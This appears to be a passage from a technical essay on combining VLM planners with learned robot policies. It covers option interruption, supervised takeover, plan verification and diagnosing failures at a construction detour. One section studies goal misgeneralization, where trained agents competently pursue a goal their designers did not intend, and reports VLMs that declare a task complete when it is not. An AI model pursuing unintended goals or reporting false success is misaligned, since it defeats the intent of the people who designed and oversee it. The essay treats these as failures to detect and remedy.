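Suppose the planner's override has turned the delivery robot's wheels 15° to the right, while the policy's smoothing filter still holds its last command, 10° to the left. The wheels could jerk through 25° when the policy regains control, so the program should set the filter to 15° right beforehand. If the policy has an internal memory, the program should also keep feeding it observations and the executed actions during the override.

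In industrial control, keeping the idle controller matched to the real motion usually makes a dwell time unnecessary, according to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026). But that experience comes from simple controllers with well-understood internal states, and a neural policy that never trained with overrides may respond badly to a history of actions it didn't choose.

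### A subgoal as an option

RL has a formal way to describe when an agent should abandon a subgoal. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three parts:

- a start condition, which specifies the states where the option is available
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

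The option "pass the bollard on the left" could be available whenever the left side is open. Its policy steers the robot until the robot is past the bollard or 5 seconds have gone by. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. In the delivery robot, the planner is the higher-level policy.

The agent doesn't have to wait for the stopping condition. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the expected return from letting the higher-level policy choose again. Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting whenever

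Q(s, o) < V(s)

never lowers the expected return from any state. It raises the return from every state where the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption. At each interruption, the agent exchanges a future worth Q for one worth more. Repeating the exchange at later opportunities can't undo the gain. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise their average reward.

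In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent travels between landmarks to reach a goal. It takes 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark and 474 if it can interrupt each leg and cut the corners. In another, the agent moves a weight to a target position. Without interruption, the weight has to come to rest halfway, and the task takes over 200 steps instead of 121.

### When interruption does harm

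The theorem requires exact values for a fixed higher-level policy, and it assumes that switching is instant and carries no penalty. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) constructs a case where wrong values trap the agent. The better of two options gives a reward of 1 with 75% probability and 0 otherwise, while the worse one always gives 0.5. The agent starts by trying each option twice. The better option has a 1 in 16 chance of giving 0 both times, which leaves its estimated value at 0.

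An exploration rule may then propose trying the better option again. But the interruption rule compares the estimates, 0.5 for the worse option and 0 for the better one, and continues with the worse option. The agent never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake, and from then on it loses an average of 0.25 per step. If it had to choose again at every step, exploration would eventually correct the estimate.

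Refusing to explore can also help when the current option is the best one. In Liu and Jing's experiments in a small maze, a learned stopping rule took 12% to 24% fewer steps than choosing again at every step when there were two options, but 11% to 37% more when there were eight. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, describes the opposite problem, which can occur while the options are still being learned. The agent may learn to end every option after one step, so that the options no longer provide continuity.

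Switching costs can reverse the decision even when the values are exact. Suppose continuing on the left is worth 70 points and passing on the right is worth 74, but changing sides costs 6 points in lost time and added risk. Interrupting would leave the robot with 68. A better rule interrupts only if

V(s) − Q(s, o) > c,

where c is the cost of switching and V(s) leaves that cost out. If the cost is the same in both directions, the robot changes to the right only when the right is more than 6 points better, and back only when the left is more than 6 points better. The switching cost therefore creates the two thresholds of hysteresis.

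The training objective in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) includes a penalty for switching options, and *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* (2016) uses a similar margin in its interruption rule. But a fixed penalty needs careful tuning, and a penalty based on how long options last can keep an agent on an option it should leave. To avoid both problems, *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) bases the penalty on the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative.

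For the delivery robot, c must also cover the 20 ticks the planner needs to choose again. If the bollard is closer than 2.8 m, the robot needs an alternative that is ready immediately, such as braking.

### Rewording before taking over

RoboHarness-Zero, a system that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, tested on a simulated kitchen robot, increases the VLM's authority in stages. A VLA with frozen weights controls the robot and receives the user's full instruction. The VLM checks on it about every 8 seconds and normally leaves it alone:

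1. The VLM divides the task into stages and looks for progress on the current one, such as the gripper getting at least 2 cm closer to its target than before.
2. If progress has stalled, the VLM can reword the instruction while the VLA keeps control.
3. After two verified physical failures at the same stage, such as two missed grasps, the VLM can take over and move the robot with short programs. A dropped object, an unsafe motion or a confirmed wrong target can justify an earlier takeover.
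4. The takeover has a limited number of control steps, initially 1.5 times the skill's usual duration. It ends early after 150 steps without progress.
5. To return control, the VLM positions the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, and keeps hold of any object. It then sends the instruction for the current stage and checks the VLA's progress after a short time.

In one episode, the robot had to pick out a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board. When the grasp stalled, the VLM reworded the instruction to name the green-handled peeler, but the VLA delivered a knife. The VLM then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the VLA finished the task. The limit on takeovers matters because the VLM can also be wrong, as it was in Doom, where committed plans ended at closed doors.

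The researchers ran the same 200 scenes with and without supervision. As a control, they also repeated the original instruction every 8 seconds without using a VLM:

| Method | All 200 scenes | The 115 scenes the VLA solved alone | The 85 scenes it failed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Repeated instruction | 113 | 96 | 17 |
| RoboHarness-Zero | 141 | 104 | 37 |

RoboHarness-Zero raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%, while a control that repeated the instruction reached 56.5%. The VLM's decisions therefore account for most of the improvement. The control failed on 19 of the original successes and succeeded on 17 of the original failures, which shows how much results vary between runs. RoboHarness-Zero failed on 11 of the original successes, but the control also failed on all 11, so RoboHarness-Zero's interventions may not have caused those failures.

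Of the 37 rescued scenes, 12 involved rewording alone and 15 involved a takeover. The other 10 had no intervention, and the control condition also solved 9 of them. Takeovers also occurred in 9 of the 11 lost scenes. In three of these losses, the robot missed a grasp and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In five cases, the VLA failed to find or select the target after control returned to it.

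Whether supervision is worthwhile depends on how good the policy already is. If the policy succeeds with probability b, and supervision keeps a share r of its successes and rescues a share s of its failures, the new success rate is

b·r + (1 − b)·s.

With RoboHarness-Zero, supervision kept 90.4% of the policy's successes and rescued 43.5% of its failures, which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5% (0.575 × 0.904 + 0.425 × 0.435). At the same rescue rate, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would benefit only if supervision kept about 98% of its successes. Shen and colleagues also applied the rules to four other policies on 50 scenes. Each policy's success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, and together they lost only 1 of their 59 successes.

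These results don't include the harm from delay, because the simulator paused while the VLM answered. Each episode averaged 71 VLM requests, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the running time. The main VLA had also learned from recorded robot trajectories. Rewording may not suit an RL policy with a few fixed commands, and in Zhang's tests it did harm without an undo step. An RL policy might also fail from the positions where a takeover leaves the robot, so engineers should start some training episodes there.

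### Accepting a plan only after simulating it

A program can also test the fast policy's plan before the robot moves. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, do this in Dual-MP, a system that plans paths around obstacles on a two-dimensional map. The fast policy is a small network trained to imitate a slower solver, and that solver takes the place of a VLM:

1. The program simulates the policy's path to the goal. At every step, a filter blocks movements that would cause a collision and selects a safe alternative, such as staying still.
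2. The program accepts the path only if it reaches the goal without a collision.
3. Otherwise, the program calls the slow solver if enough time remains.
4. If the solver doesn't find a satisfactory path in time, the program returns the best path from the policy.

The last step weakens the veto, because that path has already failed the check. A real robot should stop instead, wherever stopping is safe.

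Yan and colleagues tested two slow solvers. One optimises the path over many future steps, and the other corrects only the next movement. The table gives averages over six types of map, with 500 maps of each type:

| Method | Success | Average planning time | 90th percentile of planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s | 0.31 s |
| Optimising solver alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s | 7.09 s |
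| Dual-MP with the optimising solver | 85.1% | 4.98 s | 8.09 s |
| One-step solver alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s | 1.45 s |
| Dual-MP with the one-step solver | 84.1% | 0.98 s | 2.28 s |

With the optimising solver, Dual-MP reduced the average planning time by 13%, but the 90th percentile rose by 14% because both systems have to run when the policy's path is rejected. Most of the reduction came from open maps. On maps with a few large obstacles, the average fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds, while on long slalom courses it rose slightly. With the one-step solver, the average rose by half. Accepted paths from the policy also tended to be longer or closer to obstacles than the optimising solver's paths.

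Dual-MP's check is reliable in these tests because it uses the same equations of motion and obstacle map as the tests. On a real sidewalk, the simulation would contain errors. Suppose 60 of every 100 plans are good and the simulation wrongly passes one in ten of the bad ones. The program would accept 60 good plans and 4 bad ones, so about 6% of the accepted plans would fail. If all the bad plans crossed wet concrete that was missing from the map, the program would accept them all.

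Small errors can also accumulate along a path. If the simulated robot moves 5% too fast, its position after 4 seconds at 1.4 m/s is wrong by 28 cm, enough to cause a collision in a narrow gap. Dual-MP's obstacles are also stationary, whereas a pedestrian could block a path after the program has accepted it. The delivery robot would therefore need to leave a safety margin and repeat the check with each new image.

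The same check would work for an RL policy, because it tests the path regardless of how the policy learned to produce it. A VLM planner could improve the simulation by adding hazards such as wet concrete to the map, if its answers arrived in time.

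## Where unreasonable decisions in unfamiliar environments come from

Even with these safeguards, a robot in a new place can make a decision that looks foolish. Engineers then need to find out whether the decision was unreasonable and which part of the system caused it.

### Judging the decision, not the outcome

Recall that a decision is unreasonable if the information available to the two models together should have ruled it out. Three accidents show how this works:

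| What happens to the delivery robot | What the models' information indicated | Unreasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| It crosses on a green signal, and a speeding car runs the red light and hits it | Crossing was safe, as it nearly always is | No, this is bad luck |
| It drives over a paving slab with a hollow underneath, and the slab breaks | Nothing, because the slab looked like all the others | No, neither model could have avoided the error |
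| It drives into wet concrete that the planner had already identified | The planner's answer ruled out that path | Yes, one model could have prevented the error |

An unreasonable decision can also turn out well. If the robot crosses a trench on a loose plank and the plank holds, a count of accidents won't include the mistake.

A planner's warning that arrives after the wheels reach the concrete does not count as available information, because the program could not have used it. But the program did have the information that the scene was strange and that an answer takes 2 seconds, so driving on at full speed may still have been unreasonable. Information in the camera image counts as available even if neither model extracted it, because otherwise a model that recognised nothing could never make an unreasonable decision.

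To apply the definition, engineers could give a reviewer everything the two models had received by that moment, without revealing the outcome, and ask whether the action was acceptable.

### Six faults at one construction detour

Suppose builders have closed the sidewalk ahead of the delivery robot. A sign with a pedestrian symbol and an arrow points left, to a ramp and a fenced walkway in the parking lane. On the right, workers use a gap in the barrier that leads to an open trench. The robot should take the walkway. In each row of the table, one stage fails and the others work:

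| Stage | Fault |
|---|---|
| Perception | The planner reads the arrow from its reflection in a shop window, where it points right |
| The planner's assumptions | The planner reads the arrow correctly but assumes that the sign is for cars |
| Subgoal | The planner chooses the walkway but sends "go past the barrier", and the gap also satisfies that command |
| Trigger | The gap looks like an ordinary stretch of sidewalk to the policy, its confidence stays high, and the program never calls the planner |
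| Age of the advice | The planner answers "follow the barrier on the right" while the gap is closed, and a worker opens it before the answer arrives |
| Execution | The policy receives a correct waypoint on the ramp, but the ramp is steeper than any in training and the robot slides back towards the gap |

The robot ends up at the gap every time, so engineers could not identify the cause from a video of the accident. They would need a log of the planner's description of the scene, the facts its plan depended on, the exact subgoal, the time of each call and each picture, and the difference between commanded and measured motion.

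Several of these faults have appeared in tests. In Doom, the VLM treated closed doors as needing keys. The quadruped's planner chose target positions from which the pushing policy couldn't push. The fast driving policy ran red lights in towns where it had never trained.

### A capable policy with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. For example, a robot might steer smoothly through a gap but head for the wrong destination. A robot that slides off a ramp because it lacks the skill to stay on has a capability failure instead.

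*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2021, all with PPO agents. One was the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin when it isn't in its usual place. Another agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

A third agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The reward function was correct in all these experiments, but the training levels did little or nothing to favor the intended goal over the one the agent learned.

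The policy stays confident because its action probabilities depend on features that were useful in training. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the policy doesn't represent the coin, in which case a misplaced coin changes none of those features.

The value function gave no early warning either. The 2021 researchers compared its output on 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimated value was highest near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the estimated value was higher at the wall than beyond it. The drop in value could have triggered an alarm, but by then the agent had already passed the coin.

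The delivery robot could learn a wrong goal in the same way. If every simulated route follows the sidewalk, "continue along the sidewalk" and "follow the marked pedestrian route" earn the same reward. At the detour, the gap is in line with the sidewalk, so a policy that learned the first goal steers the robot toward it with high confidence.

More varied training can prevent this, but the amount of variation required differs between tasks. In the 2021 experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level.

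*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports results for standard PPO training on random levels in three grid worlds. In two of them, the agent learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough for it to learn the right goal.

Their explanation extends the earlier bound on ignoring an instruction. If the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average return by at most α. So if α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

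Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the policy's own. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods choose more of those levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the underlying levels, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal, but standard training did not.

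However, these methods need a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests task, a poor estimate made one of them do worse than standard training. The methods also can't select a situation that the simulator never produces. If no simulated street has a signed detour, they can't measure the delivery robot's regret on streets that do.

### Information the policy has but overrides

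In a related problem, policies trained by imitation may reach for the place where an object was in training even after it has moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six vision-language-action models on LIBERO tasks after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and usually went to the old location in the rest.

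Inside π0.5, though, the part of the network that processes the object's name did respond to the new location. To find out why the arm went elsewhere, the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time, and counted reaches under a stricter criterion:

| Version of π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Without the route through the image | 0 |
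| Without the direct route from instruction to action | 64 |

The route through the image guided the arm to the object's current position, while the direct route pulled it back to the old one. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict because both routes lead the arm to the same place.

Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second raised the success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining. A similar adjustment probably wouldn't help the CoinRun agent, which seems to have no internal representation of the coin to strengthen. Its designers would have to change the training or use another model to detect the coin. An RL policy could have either problem, so engineers should test whether its features contain the information it needs before choosing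 a remedy.

### What VLM planners get wrong in new scenes

A VLM is much more likely than a small policy to recognise a construction site. But recent tests suggest that current VLMs are often better at recognising objects than at tracking where the robot is and what its actions have achieved.

*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) gave nine VLMs control of a simulated human body in 41 houses. Every half second of simulated movement, the VLM chose a simple action such as walking a short distance, turning or sitting. A separate model generated the motion and the simulator kept the body balanced, so most failures came from the VLM's decisions.

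The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed only 16.8% of the tasks that involved finding a piece of furniture and sitting on it. Recognition was not the main obstacle. The target appeared clearly in Gemini's view in 69.9% of all episodes, and Gemini reported it in 64.9%. Across the nine models, 68% of the episodes in which the VLM found the target still ended without the body stopping within 20 cm of it:

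| Reason for not reaching a target already found | Share of these failures |
|---|---|
| The VLM declared arrival too early | 30% |
| The body arrived, but the VLM kept it moving | 20% |
| The VLM lost sight of the target and didn't find it again, or found it too late | 17% |
| The body was stuck against an obstacle, and the VLM kept ordering it forward | 14% |
| The body kept turning or moving without getting closer | 10% |
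| The VLM reported a target that had left its view | 9% |

These VLMs received images and a text history but no measurements of contact or body position. In a two-model robot, the fast policy usually has such measurements. The delivery robot's wheel sensors would show immediately that it was stuck, so it would be unreasonable, by the working definition, for the planner to keep commanding it forward. Passing that measurement to the planner would be an easy fix.

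Newer models have improved, but some of the same errors remain. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs in October 2026. The best planner, Astra, completed 80.3% of 157 planning tasks, but all ten models failed all eight sitting tasks from HumanCLAW. In one sitting task, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model each ordered the body to sit, reported success and stopped, although the body was not properly seated.

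Camera movement also caused errors. When an object moved between two pictures from a fixed camera, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon detected the movement in all 50 trials. When the camera's view also changed a lot, Astra missed 26 of the 50 movements and Gemini 4 Argon missed 37. A delivery robot's camera is nearly always moving, so its planner could fail to detect that a barrier has shifted.

Other errors match specific rows of the detour table. In *Plan-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max mistook reflections for real objects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a model told to put soap in a bath made a sensible plan but used the wrong location in the subgoal, placing the soap on the "Bathtub" object when the task required "BathtubBasin".

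VLM planners can repeatedly make the same faulty assumption. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that had to fetch a bowl from inside a closed cabinet. The VLM planner consistently treated the bowl as within reach and left out the step of opening the cabinet. A planner that allowed for the bowl being hidden opened the cabinet first, and its plan would have worked whether or not the bowl was inside. *3DGSNav* (2026) reports that VLMs also tend to explore areas with weak visual clues rather than completely unexplored ones.

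A planner can also misread the result of an action. In *VLM-DEWM* (2026), when an object slipped from the gripper, VLMs without a memory consistently interpreted its disappearance as a successful placement and moved on to the next subtask.

*CLARO* (2026) tested a robot that grasps objects in clutter, and its manual review attributed ten failures in 100 episodes to the planner. The planner never identified the target in five of them, chose an ineffective strategy in three and repeated useless actions in two, so no single correction would remove all these errors.

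Asking the VLM to check its own answer helps only if the check is reliable. In HumanCLAW, a separate prompt checked each proposed movement for specific problems, such as sitting with no seat behind the body. Removing this check cut navigation success from 27% to 2% in 100 episodes with one VLM. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen model was given a more general prompt to review 18 of its own spatial answers. It corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong, though 18 answers are too few to estimate how often such a review does harm.

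### When the trigger and the planner fail together

Errors by the policy, the trigger and the planner can combine so that adding the planner barely helps. Suppose the policy alone is wrong in 30% of cases. The trigger calls the planner in 80% of those cases, but also in 20% of the cases where the policy is right. The planner is right 70% of the time, and its answer always replaces the policy's.

Let e be the policy's error rate, d the share of errors the trigger catches, f the rate of needless calls and q the planner's accuracy. The total error rate is

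e(1 − d) + (1 − q)·(e·d + f·(1 − e)).

The first term covers errors that the trigger misses, and the second covers wrong answers from the planner. The table compares these numbers with an unfamiliar environment where detection and planner accuracy both fall to 50%:

| Errors per 100 decisions | Familiar environment | Unfamiliar environment |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is wrong and the trigger misses it | 6.0 | 15.0 |
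| The trigger catches the error, but the planner is wrong too | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| The policy is right, but a needless call brings a wrong answer | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Total | 17.4 | 29.5 |

The planner cuts the error rate from 30% to 17.4% in the familiar environment but only to 29.5% in the unfamiliar one, where it corrects 7.5 errors per 100 decisions and introduces 7 new ones. If needless calls also rose to 50%, so that the trigger fired at random, the error rate would be 40% and the robot would do better without the planner.

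The example holds the policy's error rate at 30% to isolate the effect of the trigger and the planner. In practice the policy's error rate would probably rise too, giving the planner more errors to correct. If the policy erred in 60% of cases, the weakened trigger and planner would still reduce the total error rate to 49%. The planner's accuracy also does not necessarily fall in a new environment. On DSADF's unseen Crafter tasks, the VLM supplied steps that the policy had never practised.

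The formula also assumes that the planner is equally accurate whether the policy was right or wrong, and whether the error was easy or hard for the trigger to catch. It assumes that every answer from the planner arrives in time and that the policy carries it out correctly.

The models probably do not fail independently, because a scene that is hard for one is often hard for another. In Huang and colleagues' results, all ten VLMs failed the same 15 of 157 tasks. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been roughly 0.1. Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% of all the tasks, but only 11 (35%) of the 31 that Astra failed.

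Suppose the delivery robot's planner had a similar weakness, with 35% accuracy where the policy errs and 85% elsewhere. Its average accuracy would still be 70%, but the total error rate would rise from 17.4% to

6 + 24 × 0.65 + 14 × 0.15 = 23.7%.

Two VLMs probably share more weaknesses than a VLM and a small RL policy do, so this example may be too pessimistic. But different kinds of models can also make the same error. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes VLAs that close the gripper on nothing, move to the destination as if carrying the object, and open the gripper. If the planner also judges the placement successful, neither model will detect the failure. Engineers should therefore measure the planner's accuracy on the policy's actual errors rather than rely on its average accuracy.

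### Replacing one part with a perfect one

Engineers can find out which component limits a system by replacing one component at a time with a perfect version, repeating the same tasks and measuring the improvement. In a simulator, they can give the planner the true positions of all objects, replace its subgoals with correct ones, or pause the simulation during planner calls so that advice is never late.

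The gains from perfecting the planner and the policy separately sum to less than the gain from perfecting both. Suppose a task succeeds only if the planner is right, with 70% probability, and the policy carries out the plan, with 40% probability. If the two are independent, the success rate is 28%. A perfect planner would raise it to 40%, a gain of 12 points, and a perfect policy would raise it to 70%, a gain of 42 points. Perfecting both would raise it to 100%, a gain of 72 points. The additional 18 points come from tasks where both the planner and the policy would have failed.

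*LADDER* (2026) applies this method to simulated robot-arm tasks that require between 1 and 10 objects to be moved. A VLM divides each task into subgoals, and an imitation-trained policy carries them out. The results cover 2,024 episodes per system:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, with the full instruction | 11.0% |
| VLM planner, moving on whenever the gripper opens after a grasp | 21.7% |
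| The same, with a VLM checking each subgoal first | 25.0% |
| True subgoals, with perfect checks from the simulator | 29.6% |

Without verification, the planner often moved on from a subgoal before the policy had finished it. This caused between 32.6% and 43.4% of all subgoals to fail, depending on the version. Verification cut that share to 3.4%, and the share that failed from any planner-related cause to 7.1%. But it raised task success by only 3.3 points, because many of the subgoals that the planner no longer abandoned then failed during execution.

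Even with perfect subgoals and checks, the policy left about 70% of the tasks unfinished, so it was the main limit. It often failed to grasp or move the object, or ran out of time retrying an early subgoal. It succeeded on 85.4% of tasks with a single subgoal. If each step had independently succeeded at that rate, about 45% of tasks with five subgoals would have succeeded, but only 11.1% did, even with perfect planning and checks. Longer tasks have more objects in the scene, and each step starts from wherever the previous one left the arm and the objects. The policy may therefore have faced increasingly unfamiliar situations, even though each subgoal was of a familiar kind.

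Results from replacing the policy support the same conclusion. PSP-Agent, which used the same VLM with programmed movements instead of a learned policy, succeeded 40.1% of the time. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the policy's effect, since PSP-Agent also received exact depth measurements from the simulator.

LADDER's simulator pauses while the models compute, so its analysis doesn't cover outdated advice. An RL policy might also be better at recovering from its own mistakes, and the percentages could change a lot. The method of replacing one part at a time doesn't depend on how the policy learned.

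The opposite result came from Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, who studied a system with no VLM or RL policy. Both levels plan by searching for actions in a learned model of the world. The upper level chooses a subgoal, and the lower level looks for movements to reach it. On a task that involves pushing a block to a target some distance away, success rates were:

| System | Success |
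|---|---|
| Lower level alone | 52.7% |
| Both levels | 38.7% |
| Lower level with true subgoals from recorded solutions | 73.3% |

Adding the upper level made the system worse, but giving the lower level true subgoals nearly doubled its success rate. The lower level could therefore carry out good subgoals, but the upper level was producing bad ones.

The upper level's search exploited errors in its own model. It looked for a sequence of two large steps whose predicted end state was as close as possible to the goal. For the steps it found, the prediction error for the end state was only 0.011, compared with 0.216 for steps taken from real recordings. But the intermediate state was a poor subgoal for the lower level, with an error of 0.347 compared with 0.081 for the recorded steps.

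Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to steps similar to those in the training data, which raised success to 48.7%. Following the resulting sequence of subgoals without choosing new ones raised it to 64.0%. But for more distant goals, following a fixed sequence reduced success from 32.7% to 22.0%, probably because errors in the later subgoals went uncorrected. A VLM planner doesn't usually search this way, but choosing the highest-scoring of many subgoals, as SayCan does, carries a similar risk.

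Sometimes both the planner and the policy need work. When Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's plans with correct ones in their long household tasks, the share of required steps completed rose from 16.0% to 25.2%. Planning errors therefore accounted for about 9 points, but the robot still failed to complete most steps with a correct plan. Removing GPT-4o's images instead lowered the share only from 16.0% to 15.1%, so the images had improved its plans very little.

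Replacing a component with a perfect one can also give misleading results if the other components haven't trained with the replacement, as with ORCHID's policy, which had adapted to ORCHID's planner. So if correct subgoals don't help the delivery robot at the detour, engineers should check whether the policy has trained with subgoals of that form before concluding that it can't drive up the ramp.
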